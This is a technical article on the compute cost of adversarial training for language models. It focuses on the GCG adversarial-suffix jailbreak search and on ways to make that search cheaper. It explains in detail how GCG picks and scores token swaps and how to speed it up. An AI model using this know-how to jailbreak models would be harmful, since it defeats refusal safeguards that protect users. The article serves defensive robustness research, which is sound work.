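# The compute cost of discrete attack search in adversarial training of language models

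## Adversarial training and the attack inside the training loop

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model more resistant to attack. During training, an attack searches for inputs on which the model fails, and the training procedure then adjusts the model to handle them better. Researchers developed the method for image classifiers. Since 2023 they have also applied it to large language models, with the aim of making them keep refusing harmful requests even when someone has reworded or altered the requests. For images, the attack takes at most some tens of times as much computation as the adjustment, but for text it can take many thousands of times as much. Much of the research on adversarial training of language models is about reducing that ratio.

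A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of some 30,000 to 150,000 entries. Its first layer replaces each token with an embedding, a long list of numbers learned for that token, and the later layers do arithmetic on these lists. The output is a probability for every possible next token. One run of the model on an input is a forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which works back through the layers to compute the gradient. The gradient gives, for each number in the model, how much the loss (a measure of how wrong the output was) would change if that number changed slightly. The training procedure then moves the model's weights a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. Compute is usually measured in FLOPs, or floating-point arithmetic operations. A backward pass takes about twice as many FLOPs as a forward pass,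 the standard ratio that *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) uses to calculate the compute an attack requires, so an ordinary training step on one example takes about as many FLOPs as three forward passes.

Developers teach chat models to refuse harmful requests by fine-tuning, which trains an already capable model further on a smaller set of examples or human preferences. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets such a model to comply anyway. People write some jailbreaks, and language models produce others by rephrasing the request. A third kind, the adversarial suffix, is a string of tokens that a search algorithm appends to the request. The best-known such algorithm is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang et al., 2023).

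The usual yardstick is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets the model to comply. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, define it for a behaviour $y$, an attack $g$ that produces $N$ test prompts $x_i$, and a target model $f$ as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} c(f_T(x_i),y),$$

where $f_T(x_i)$ is the model's reply, cut off after $T$ tokens, and $c$ is a classifier that outputs 1 if the reply exhibits the behaviour and 0 if it does not. The cut-off is less innocent than it looks. With the keyword-matching checks common in earlier work, Mazeika and colleagues found that the choice of $T$ alone could change the ASR by up to 30%, so success rates from different papers are often not comparable.

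### The inner search and the outer update

The standard statement of adversarial training comes from work on images, by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $x$ for an input with correct label $y$, $L$ for the loss, and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over the data. The inner maximum is the attack, which holds the weights fixed and finds the change $\delta$ to the input that gives the highest loss. The outer minimum is the training, which changes the weights to reduce the loss on these worst cases. Below, "inner search" means the attack and "outer update" means the weight change. The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains the changes the attacker can make, so it is part of the threat model,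 the assumptions about what an attacker can do. For images, $\mathcal{S}$ usually lets the attacker alter every pixel, but only by an amount too small for a person to notice.

Adversarial training needs extra compute because the search for the worst $\delta$ is nested inside the minimization over $\theta$. The worst $\delta$ depends on $\theta$, so once an update has changed the weights, the previous attack may no longer be the worst one, and strictly speaking the search has to start again. In principle, the search should also find the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues appealed to Danskin's theorem, which states that for smooth functions the gradient at the inner maximum gives a descent direction for the whole objective. Neural networks do not quite satisfy the theorem's conditions, and practical attacks find only approximate maxima, so the case for the method rested on experiments in which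 the loss on attacked examples fell steadily during training. An approximate search that uses less compute may therefore be good enough, but the theory does not specify how approximate it can be.

Language models need a different loss, because there is no single correct label. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, write the objective that Mazeika and colleagues introduced as

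$$\min_{\theta}\Big\{-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(\tilde y\mid \hat x^*)+\log(1-p_\theta(y\mid \hat x^*))\big]-\mathbb{E}_{u}\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\Big\}.$$

In the first average, $x$ is a harmful request, $y$ a harmful reply to it and $\tilde y$ a refusal. The inner search covers all the versions of the request that the threat model allows and picks the one, $\hat x^*$, that makes the harmful reply most probable. The outer update then raises the probability of the refusal on that prompt and lowers that of the harmful reply. The last term averages over ordinary requests with good answers, marked $u$ for utility. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) says this term is necessary to prevent degenerate behaviour, such as scoring perfectly on the rest of the objective by refusing everything.

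### What the search costs for images

Slightly changing a pixel's value gives another valid pixel, so an attack can take the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, shift every pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss, clip the result to stay inside $\mathcal{S}$, and repeat. Each step improves all the pixels at once and takes one forward and one backward pass, about as much compute as a weight update. Training with a $K$-step attack therefore takes roughly $K+1$ times as much compute, as Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, so the search share (the fraction of training compute used by the inner search) is $K/(K+1)$, or 91% for ten steps.

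The attack commonly runs for ten steps. Mądry and colleagues used seven on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and 40 on the handwritten digits of MNIST. *You Only Propagate Once* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) timed adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with a Wide ResNet, a standard image classifier, and tested each trained network against a 20-step attack.

| Attack steps per update | Training time (minutes) | Multiple of ordinary training | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy under attack |
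|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 233 | 1 | 95.03% | 0.00% |
| 3 | 1,134 | 4.9 | 90.07% | 39.18% |
| 5 | 1,574 | 6.8 | 89.65% | 43.85% |
| 10 | 2,713 | 11.6 | 87.30% | 47.04% |

Ordinary training took 3.88 hours and training with the ten-step attack took 45.22, close to the elevenfold increase that the $K+1$ rule predicts. The first three steps gave most of the robustness. Going from three to ten multiplied the training time by 2.4 and raised accuracy under attack by about eight points. This pattern does not hold in general. On MNIST, the same researchers found that a network trained with five steps had 42.39% accuracy under a 40-step attack, compared with 96.56% for one trained with 40 steps.

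An elevenfold increase is bearable, and later methods soon reduced it. Shafahi and colleagues used a single backward pass for both the weight update and the attack step, replaying each batch of images several times. Their CIFAR-10 training took 785 minutes, against 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for the seven-step method, with no loss of robustness. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, showed that one attack step per update can work if it starts from a random perturbation. Accuracy under attack reached 46% after 12 minutes of training, compared with 51% after 69 minutes for a seven-step attack with the same speed-ups. When the single step started from the unperturbed image, or was too large, accuracy under attack fell to zero. Zhan, Wang and Xiong (2025), in *Accelerating Adversarial Training on Under-Utilized GPU*, still describe single-step methods as either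 less robust than multi-step ones or dependent on extensive tuning. The debate in vision concerns methods that multiply training compute by between one and a few dozen.

### Why text is different

None of this carries over directly to text, because tokens are discrete. An attack can shift a token's embedding a small distance in the direction the gradient indicates, but the result generally matches no token in the vocabulary, so a user could not type it. An attack that must end in text has to swap whole tokens instead. With a vocabulary of 30,000, there are about $3.5\times10^{89}$ possible suffixes of 20 tokens.

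Gradients still help a little by estimating how the loss would change if one token replaced another. The estimate is based on infinitesimal changes, but a token swap is a large jump, so the attack uses it only to shortlist candidates. The attack then has to run the model on the candidates to see which ones help, and these forward passes account for most of GCG's computation. It also improves only one token at a time, whereas an image attack improves every pixel in each step.

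Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) were the first to assess the compute required for this search against the needs of adversarial training, in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, written within months of GCG's publication. They estimated that existing attacks on language models required five to six orders of magnitude more compute than attacks in vision, and therefore suggested defining attackers by their compute budget. Their reference attack optimised a 20-token suffix over 500 steps and used 513,000 model evaluations, spread over two models with seven billion parameters each. They reckoned that one to five gradient computations suffice for an image. Dividing the evaluations by the gradient computations gives a factor of roughly 100,000 to 500,000, in line with their estimate.

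For a defender who runs a full search of this kind before every outer update, the search would take 171,000 times as much compute as the update itself, if each evaluation counts as one forward pass and an update counts as three. An hour of fine-tuning would then become more than nineteen years on the same hardware. This is a worst case because it assumes a complete attack from scratch on every training prompt. Still, it shows why Jain and colleagues judged training on optimiser-made prompts to be "computationally infeasible" and did not attempt it.

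As a substitute, they mixed harmful prompts that people had written in an earlier red-teaming exercise (an organised effort to provoke bad behaviour from a model) into ordinary instruction data. A fifth of the training samples were harmful prompts with a refusal as the target. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, which had no instruction training yet, and Alpaca, the same model after instruction training. They then measured how often each complied with harmful requests, with and without an adversarial suffix.

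| Starting model | Share of harmful prompts | ASR, plain requests | ASR, with adversarial suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0 | 95% | 96% |
| LLaMA-7B | 20% | 94% | 96% |
| Alpaca | 20% | 89% | 95% |

The defence gave almost no protection against the suffix. A harsher variant, which also lowered the probability of the harmful reply recorded in the red-teaming data, made the model unusable. The model answered most instructions by repeating "cannot" or "harm", and when the share of harmful prompts was lower, it repeated a single token.

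These numbers are weak evidence about adversarial training because, as Mazeika and colleagues later noted, the experiment had no inner search. The prompts were a fixed set, and no adversary optimised against the model during training. The models were also poor test subjects. They complied with 89 to 95% of harmful requests that carried no attack, so they had hardly learned to refuse, and an adversarial suffix could raise compliance only a little. Vicuna, another seven-billion-parameter model in the same study, would have been a better test because it complied with 5% of plain requests and 79% of attacked ones. The experiment does show that a modest number of human-written prompts is no substitute for the missing search.

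The view that adversarial training was infeasible for language models did not last long. In November 2023 Ge, Zhou and colleagues, in *MART*, had a second language model write the attacks and retrained both models over four rounds, which cut the rate of unsafe replies by up to 84.7% on their adversarial test prompts. In February 2024 Mazeika and colleagues put GCG itself inside the fine-tuning loop in R2D2, which Xhonneux and colleagues describe as the first adversarial training algorithm to improve a language model's robustness against a range of attacks. Running GCG during training was practical only because R2D2 ran far less of the search per update than the full attack requires. In April 2026 Fu and Wang still wrote that the compute needed for discrete search restricts the practical use of adversarial training on language models.

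## What one search for an adversarial suffix costs

GCG scores each suffix by how probable it makes a target, which is a short opening that a compliant reply might have. The loss is lower when that probability is higher. One forward pass over the request, suffix and target together gives the probability of every target token, so GCG can score a suffix without generating a reply.

### One step, pass by pass

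Each GCG step starts with one forward and one backward pass on the current suffix. GCG uses the results to rank every possible single-token swap by its estimated effect on the loss. A 20-token suffix and a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens give 600,000 possible swaps. GCG keeps the 256 most promising tokens for each position, or 5,120 swaps in total, and samples 512 of these at random, spread evenly over the positions. Each sampled swap gives one candidate suffix.

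GCG then runs the model on every candidate and adopts the one with the lowest loss. The new suffix can still have a higher loss than the old one, as Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) point out in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*. The search tests at most 512 candidates, because it discards any whose text would split into different tokens when someone typed it in.

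One step therefore takes 513 forward passes and one backward pass. The standard search runs for 500 steps, so it takes 256,500 forward passes and 500 backward passes. Running it against two models doubles the forward passes to 513,000, which is exactly the number of evaluations in Jain and colleagues' reference attack. This suggests that they counted only forward passes. A defender who attacks only the model being trained needs half as many forward passes.

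Ranking the swaps by gradient takes far less compute than testing them, so dropping the gradient would save less than 1% of the arithmetic. It would also weaken the attack. When Geisler and colleagues tested shortlists on Llama 3 8B, random swaps had the lowest success rate under every rule they used to pick the winning candidate. Any large saving within a step has to come from testing fewer candidates or having the model process less text for each.

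### From passes to FLOPs

Each parameter of a language model accounts for roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so a forward pass through a model with $N$ parameters on $L$ tokens takes about $2NL$ FLOPs. This estimate omits the computation that compares tokens with one another, which adds little for prompts this short.

The backward pass is less clear-cut. The usual two-to-one ratio gives $4NL$, but that includes the gradient with respect to the weights, which an attack can skip because it changes only the input. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, accordingly charge $2NL$ for the backward pass of an attack, half the usual figure. *Risk Under Pressure* goes the other way and charges $6NL$, adding half again to the usual figure for GCG's work on gradients across the whole vocabulary. With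 the usual $4NL$ and $B$ candidates, a step costs

$$C_{\text{step}} \approx \underbrace{B\cdot 2NL}_{\text{testing}} + \underbrace{2NL+4NL}_{\text{ranking}} = (B+3)\cdot 2NL.$$

When $B=512$, testing candidates accounts for 99.4% of the total compute, so the disagreement over how much to count for the backward pass hardly changes the total. *Risk Under Pressure* used only 128 candidates, and varying that amount still changed the total for large models by about 1%.

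The table compares the operations of a training loop when all of them process the same number of tokens.

| Operation | FLOPs |
|---|---|
| One forward pass | $2NL$ |
| One gradient step on continuous vectors | $4NL$ |
| One weight update on one example | $6NL$ |
| One GCG step, 512 candidates | $1{,}030NL$ |
| One GCG search, 500 steps | $515{,}000NL$ |

The second row shows the attack step for a defender who perturbs the model's internal vectors and does not require the result to be text. Each step is one forward pass and one input-only backward pass. A GCG step takes about 257 times as much compute. He and colleagues ran eight of these continuous steps per update, which together would take 3% of the compute of one GCG step.

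### Checking the formula on an eight-billion-parameter model

Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, put the average GCG step on Llama 3.1 8B at $3.3\times10^{14}$ FLOPs. They used 512 candidates and the usual charge for the backward pass. For $N$ they took 7.5 billion, leaving out the embedding table, where the model only looks entries up. With $L=40$ the formula gives

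$$515 \times 2 \times 7.5\times10^{9} \times 40 \approx 3.1\times10^{14},$$

within about 6% of their figure. Working backwards from $3.3\times10^{14}$ gives about 43 tokens per candidate.

Beyer and colleagues also report that reading a finished GCG prompt once, before the model starts to reply, takes $3.2\times10^{12}$ FLOPs. By the same $2NL$ rule, that prompt has about 213 tokens, so the 43 tokens cannot be the whole input. Prefix caching, which their accounting allows for, most likely explains the difference.

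In a language model of this kind, the internal vectors for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. The request and formatting before the suffix are identical for all 512 candidates, so the model can process them once, cache the results, and start each candidate at the first suffix token. Each candidate then requires processing only the 20-token suffix, the target and a few formatting tokens between them, which is consistent with a total of about 43 tokens. Without the cache, each candidate would need around 235 tokens, and the step would take about $1.8\times10^{15}$ FLOPs, more than five times as many as with it.

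Caching the prefix still saves compute inside a training loop. Each weight update invalidates the cache, but a single pass over the prefix rebuilds it for all 512 candidates in the next step. Long requests benefit most, because the compute per candidate doesn't depend on how much text comes before the suffix. Caching doesn't reduce the compute for a long target, because the target comes after the suffix.

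The search on one prompt takes $1.65\times10^{17}$ FLOPs over 500 steps. Generating a 256-token reply at the end to check whether the attack worked adds less than 0.01%.

### Batching, memory and measured times

A GPU has to fetch the model's weights from memory before using them, and one fetch can serve many tokens. GCG suits this hardware well because the GPU can process its 512 independent candidates together. Even with prefix caching, these candidates supply about 22,000 tokens per step. Batching them makes the search faster without changing the number of FLOPs.

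Evaluating a batch of candidates needs memory, since each candidate has its own intermediate results. If the batch does not fit, the program has to split it into smaller groups, which usually takes longer even though the amount of arithmetic is the same. Memory is tighter in adversarial training than in a standalone attack, because the same GPU may also have to hold the gradients and running averages used to update the weights.

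Attacks that try a single candidate per step have to fill the batch by working on many prompts at once. Geisler and colleagues ran one such attack on 17 prompts in parallel, instead of the 30 to 50 in its original configuration, because their 80-gigabyte GPU could hold no more. They divided the total time by 17 to get a time per prompt. This figure is useful to a defender with thousands of prompts to attack, but it understates the wait for someone with only one.

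Published times for the standard 500-step search with 512 candidates vary widely. Mazeika and colleagues reported 20 minutes per prompt on an A100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU from 2020. Geisler and colleagues ran the same group's code with prefix caching on the newer H100 and measured 1.3 seconds per step, or almost 11 minutes for a full search. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports roughly two hours with the code that GCG's inventors released.

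| Source | Model | Hardware | Time per step | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | 7 billion parameters | A100 | 2.4 s | 20 min |
| Geisler and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | H100, 80 GB | 1.3 s | 11 min |
| *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* | Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 13B | cluster of A100s and A6000s | 14 s | 2 hours |

The slowest search took eleven times as long as the fastest, with the same number of steps and candidates. The rows differ in model, chip and software, so no single factor explains the spread. Fewer candidates also don't guarantee a faster step. *Risk Under Pressure* reports 3 to 10 GPU-hours on an L40S for at most ten steps on each of 200 requests. That is at least 5 to 18 seconds per step with only 128 candidates, though these runs also generated a reply at every step and had a second model judge it.

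The H100 measurement is a rough check on the FLOP estimate. If a step takes $3.3\times10^{14}$ FLOPs and lasts 1.3 seconds, the GPU performs about 250 trillion operations a second, roughly a quarter of its rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic. That rate is plausible for research code, so the two estimates are compatible, though they come from different papers and slightly different versions of the model.

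### Why passes, FLOPs and seconds disagree

Counting passes leaves out input length. The 128-candidate version of GCG in *Risk Under Pressure* makes a quarter as many candidate passes per step as the standard version, but its inputs averaged 80 to 120 tokens, against about 43 in the cached runs of Beyer and colleagues. For models of equal size, multiplying passes by tokens gives it about 60% of the standard version's FLOPs, rather than the 25% that the pass count alone would suggest.

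The same correction applies to the comparison between search and training. A 500-step search on one model takes about 86,000 times as many passes as a weight update on one example. The ratio drops to about 16,000 when measured in FLOPs, with caching in the search and a full-length input of 235 tokens in the update. The search still takes far more compute than the update, but changing the unit reduces the estimated ratio about fivefold.

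FLOP counts are an incomplete measure too, because they ignore how busy the hardware is. In timings from Geisler and colleagues, generating one 128-token reply took about 1.2 seconds, nearly as long as an entire GCG step, although the step needs some 170 times as many FLOPs by the $2NL$ rule. A model generates one token at a time and has to read all its weights from memory for each, so most of the GPU's arithmetic units sit idle. Scoring 512 candidates keeps them busy. GCG's gradient computation also underuses the GPU, though to a lesser degree, because it handles one prompt at a time. It takes 0.1 of the step's 1.3 seconds, or 8% of the time for 0.6% of the FLOPs.

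Comparisons between GCG and attacks in which a language model writes the prompts depend on whether they count FLOPs or seconds. The writing model uses far fewer FLOPs, but it may save little time unless it writes many prompts in parallel. Beyer and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own lower-FLOP attacks, which generate more replies and run less search. An attacker has to generate replies in batches and work around the memory bottleneck to turn the saved FLOPs into saved time.

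*Risk Under Pressure* argues for FLOPs as the common measure because the choice of GPU, software and batch size can change running times by orders of magnitude without changing the attack. It adds that energy, GPU-hours and money can each be calculated from FLOPs using a factor that depends on the hardware or the contract, so a ranking by FLOPs also holds for them. The argument about hardware is sound, but rankings carry over only if the conversion factor is the same for every method. The factor differs more than a hundredfold between scoring a batch of candidates and generating a single reply.

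Training methods show similar discrepancies between savings in FLOPs and savings in time. A method by He and colleagues reduces the compute needed for adversarial training by running the attack on a pruned copy of the model. On the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, they estimated a 31.5% saving in FLOPs and measured a 31.8% saving in time. On Qwen2.5-3B, they estimated 41% but measured only 12.7%. They attribute the gap to fixed overheads that do not shrink with the arithmetic, such as starting each GPU operation, synchronising, and moving data. Peak memory on Qwen2.5-3B fell by 73.8%, which may be reason enough to use the method if a defender's GPU is too small for ordinary adversarial training.

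None of the three units is adequate alone. FLOPs are the fairest basis for comparing searches that work in the same way, such as GCG runs with different numbers of steps. Seconds on named hardware measure what a defender pays for, and they are necessary for comparing a method that scores text with one that generates it. Pass counts are safe to compare only when the inputs have the same length.

### Search cost and training cost

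The total cost of adversarial training is the sum of two terms,

$$C_{\text{total}} = C_{\text{search}} + C_{\text{train}},$$

and the search share is $C_{\text{search}}/C_{\text{total}}$. He and colleagues split the compute in this way for each method they compare, and charge $C_{\text{train}}$ at $6N$ FLOPs per training token when the method updates all the weights.

Which compute to include in the search term depends partly on the purpose of the count. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, include every model that contributes to a jailbreak, such as one that judges the replies. They also warn that an attack which starts from ready-made prompts or suffixes appears to need less compute than it does, because someone else did the earlier search. A defender who trains on a downloaded collection of attacks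 also benefits from this uncounted search. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox for robustness research, records the compute for finding a prompt separately from the compute for sampling replies to it. Finding the prompt takes nearly all the compute in GCG, while sampling takes nearly all of it in Best-of-N jailbreaking, which makes random changes to a request and samples replies until one is harmful.

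Suppose that GCG runs for $K$ steps on each prompt before an update, and that search and update process inputs of the same length. Dividing both terms by $2NL$ gives

$$\text{search share} = \frac{K(B+3)}{K(B+3)+3}.$$

With 512 candidates and 500 steps, search's share of the compute is 99.999%. With a single step it is still 99.4%, although the total compute has fallen by a factor of almost 500. To halve the share to about 50%, a defender would have to run only one GCG step for every 172 updates. The search share is therefore a poor measure of progress for text attacks, because it stays close to 100% even when savings turn an impossible training run into an ordinary one.

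Search also takes most of the compute in methods that are in use. He and colleagues compared several forms of adversarial training on film reviews, using language models trained as classifiers rather than to refuse harmful requests. One was a version of R2D2, which reuses stored prompts to avoid searching from scratch. On Llama 3.1 8B, it needed $3.75\times10^{15}$ FLOPs per 512-token training example. At six FLOPs per parameter and token, the weight update accounts for about $2.5\times10^{13}$ of that, so search still took around 99%. On the two smaller models, it took around 97%.

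For eight steps on internal vectors, by contrast, they estimate the search share at about two-thirds, lower than the 89% that the $K/(K+1)$ rule for images would give. Their attack doesn't compute weight gradients, and its backward pass stops at the layer under attack. Their outer update also takes more compute than an ordinary one because it trains on both the clean and the perturbed version of each example.

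### A full search before every update

The R2D2 run of Mazeika and colleagues made 500 updates, with eight adversarial prompts in each. Suppose that a defender kept this schedule but ran a complete search from scratch on every prompt. At 20 minutes per search on an A100, the bill would be

$$500 \times 8 \times 20\ \text{minutes} = 80{,}000\ \text{minutes} \approx 1{,}333\ \text{A100-hours},$$

before counting any time for the weight updates. On the eight-GPU machine that Mazeika and colleagues used, the searches alone would take almost seven days. Their actual run, updates included, finished in 16 hours, or 128 A100-hours.

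The FLOP estimate for Llama 3.1 8B gives a similar result. Four thousand searches at $1.65\times10^{17}$ FLOPs each come to $6.6\times10^{20}$. Updating the weights on the resulting 4,000 prompts, at 235 tokens each, takes about $4.2\times10^{16}$, so the searches take 99.99% of the compute. Training on ordinary conversations would add to the compute for weight updates, but even if it made that a hundred times larger, the searches would still take more than 99% of the total.

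The same $6.6\times10^{20}$ FLOPs would pretrain the model on about 15 billion tokens of text. That is a lot of compute for a university group fine-tuning a model, but very little for a company that pretrains on trillions of tokens. However, 4,000 attacked prompts is a small training set, and the compute grows in proportion to the number of prompts. Attacking a million prompts would take 250 times as much compute, equivalent to pretraining on about 3.7 trillion tokens.

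The estimate also assumes that every search runs for all 500 steps. Zou and colleagues' released code can stop a search once the loss falls below a chosen value, which saves compute while the model is still easy to break. As training makes the model more robust, fewer searches should reach that value early, so early stopping would save less and later updates would need close to the full estimated compute.

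## Smaller search budgets at each training step

The most direct way to make the inner search cheaper is to do less of it before each outer update. For GCG, the compute spent on one prompt is close to

$$C_{\text{search}} \approx K \times B \times 2NL,$$

for $K$ steps, $B$ candidates per step and $L$ tokens processed per candidate. The three quantities multiply, so halving each of them cuts the compute eightfold. With a cached prefix, the standard search processes about 11 million tokens per prompt. Cutting $K$ stops the search earlier and cutting $B$ makes each step a worse one. Cutting $L$ usually means shortening the suffix, which removes some attacks from the search altogether.

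### Fewer steps

Defenders train with far fewer than 500 GCG steps. R2D2 runs five per update, continuing from stored suffixes. Because GCG replaces at most one token per step, five steps from a fixed 20-token suffix would leave at least 15 of the original tokens in place. A later method, MixAT, runs 100 steps on the prompts it attacks with GCG.

Whether a short search is enough depends on how robust the model already is. Early in training, even a half-optimized suffix makes the model fail, and that failure is enough for the outer update to train on. Later, the same few steps may end on suffixes that the model already resists. The update then has little to correct, and the training loss is low even though a longer search might still break the model.

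*On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2019) measured how close attacks on images came to a local maximum of the loss. A ten-step attack came much closer at epoch 10 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) than at epochs 60 or 100. Training with a single attack step for the first 20 of 120 epochs and ten steps afterwards produced a more robust network than training with ten steps throughout. Results like this support schedules that raise attack strength over training.

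Wang and colleagues also partly answered how approximate the inner search can be. They proved that training converges up to a residual error proportional to $\delta$, a bound on how far each attack falls short of a maximum. More updates do not remove this error. The proof assumes that the loss is smooth and curves downwards around a single peak near each input, and no comparable assumption holds when an attack swaps whole tokens.

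Extra steps also stop helping image attacks after a point. In the same experiments, networks trained with 10 to 40 attack steps were about equally robust, since around a dozen steps of the size used can reach the edge of the allowed perturbation from any starting point. There is no sign of such a point for GCG. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) tested GCG on models of up to 14 billion parameters, most of them fine-tuned as classifiers for tasks such as spotting spam. GCG's success rate rose smoothly with the number of steps, whether or not the models had been adversarially trained.

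#### The precedent of one-step training

The smallest search budget is a single attack step. The results here come from image classifiers, so they show what can go wrong but are not evidence about language models.

Wong and colleagues concluded from their fast one-step method that "defenders don't need strong adversaries during training". They also named the method's main failure, catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy against a multi-step attack suddenly drops to zero partway through training. According to *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022), accuracy against the one-step attack rises rapidly at the same time. The network has learned to defeat only the weak attack, so a defender who monitors accuracy against that attack alone will see an improvement.

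The random starting perturbation that made one-step training work seems to delay this collapse but not prevent it. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it moved the collapse from about the 20th epoch to the 70th. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that a random start does not help once the allowed perturbation is large enough. In that paper, one-step training without early stopping ended at 0.00% accuracy under attack, compared with 50.48% for ten-step training. The paper explains that a random start helps by making the average perturbation smaller. A one-step attack treats the loss as linear, which is more accurate over shorter distances.

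A defender can limit the damage by occasionally using a strong attack. Wong and colleagues tested a small batch with a multi-step attack during training and stopped when accuracy fell, which raised final accuracy under attack from zero to about 39% in one failed variant and 40% in another. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) describes a run that switched to the multi-step attack for a few batches whenever the collapse began, and the network recovered each time, even without random starts. Such checks take more compute for text, because one full GCG search uses as much as 100 five-step searches.

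GCG is probably less exposed to this failure than a one-step image attack. It tests every candidate swap with a forward pass, so misleading gradients alone cannot defeat it. But it uses gradients to shortlist those candidates, so misleading gradients would leave it testing poor swaps.

The closest evidence on language models comes from Howe and colleagues, who trained classifiers on a much weaker attack than GCG. It appends ten random tokens and draws new ones until the model errs or the budget runs out. This training reduced GCG's success rate on small models from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models benefited less. Models trained on GCG did better, staying robust against a stronger version of GCG than the one used in training and against BEAST, a weaker attack that builds a suffix token by token. A shortened GCG therefore seems usable for training, at least for classifiers, but random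 tokens are a poor substitute.

### Fewer candidates

In *Faster-GCG*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) measured how GCG performs when it tests fewer candidates. They ran 500 steps per prompt against Llama 2 7B on a single RTX 3090, a consumer GPU. They compared plain GCG with their own faster search and with probe sampling, another faster search, which Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling*. The ASR here averages graded harmfulness scores from two judge models.

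| Search | Candidates per step | Final loss | ASR | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 512 | 0.247 | 65.5% | 49 min |
| GCG | 64 | 0.350 | 58.2% | 7 min |
| Probe sampling | 512 | 0.421 | 56.8% | 12 min |
| Probe sampling | 64 | 0.531 | 49.4% | 3.4 min |
| Faster-GCG | 512 | 0.244 | 67.2% | 49 min |
| Faster-GCG | 64 | 0.268 | 66.0% | 7 min |

Plain GCG ran seven times faster with an eighth of the candidates, and its attack success rate (ASR) fell by about seven points. That trade-off suits a defender who needs thousands of attacks and does not need each one to be the best possible.

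Reducing the arithmetic in an attack does not always reduce its running time by the same proportion. Zhan and colleagues found with image classifiers that an attack's running time hardly changes with the amount of data until there is enough to keep the GPU busy. On their most powerful hardware, attacking six batches of 128 images on a small network took about as long as attacking one. Sixty-four candidates were evidently enough to keep an RTX 3090 busy, but a faster GPU may need more.

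#### Choosing better candidates

Faster-GCG takes as long per step as GCG with the same number of candidates, but it picks better candidates through three modifications. The first penalises replacement tokens whose embeddings lie far from the current token's, because GCG's gradient estimate is accurate only for small changes. This raised the agreement between predicted and actual rankings from 0.044 to 0.285, where 1 is perfect. The second samples highly ranked tokens more often, whereas GCG samples evenly from its shortlist. The third records tested suffixes and skips repeats.

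Repeats make up only about 6% of GCG's evaluations, so skipping them saves little by itself. The record of evaluated suffixes matters because the other two changes make the search greedier and more likely to return to the same suffixes. Without the record, Faster-GCG's ASR fell from 66.0% to 42.2%, well below plain GCG. With all three changes, Faster-GCG did as well with 32,000 evaluations as plain GCG did with 256,000. Inside a training loop, the defender would have to clear the record after every outer update, because new weights change the loss of every suffix.

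#### Screening with a draft model

Probe sampling uses a small "draft" model, such as the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, to score all $B = 512$ candidates. Meanwhile, the target model scores a random 32 of them, the probe set. The algorithm computes an agreement score $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 from how similarly the two models rank the probe set. It then passes the draft model's best $(1-\alpha)B/R$ candidates to the target model, where $R$ is a constant that Zhao and colleagues set to 8. With GPT-2 as the draft model, $\alpha$ averaged 0.45, which leaves about 35 candidates. Including the probe set, the target model scores about 67 candidates per step, compared with 512 in GCG.

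On Llama 2 7B, filtering candidate suffixes cut GCG's time per step from 9.2 to 2.6 seconds on an A100, a 3.5-fold speedup, and cut the compute from 202 to 41 trillion FLOPs. Adding simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse suffix to avoid getting stuck, raised the speedup to 5.6. On Vicuna 7B, the speedup was 2.1 without annealing and 3.2 with it. Filtering too aggressively lowered the success rate: the attack broke 60% of a validation set at $R=64$, compared with 85% at $R=8$ and 66% for plain GCG.

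Zhao and colleagues found that probe sampling improved the attack, while Li and colleagues found that it made the attack worse. Part of the disagreement may come from scoring, since Zhao's group counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. But scoring cannot explain the higher loss in the rerun, where plain GCG with 64 candidates was both faster and slightly more successful than probe sampling with 512.

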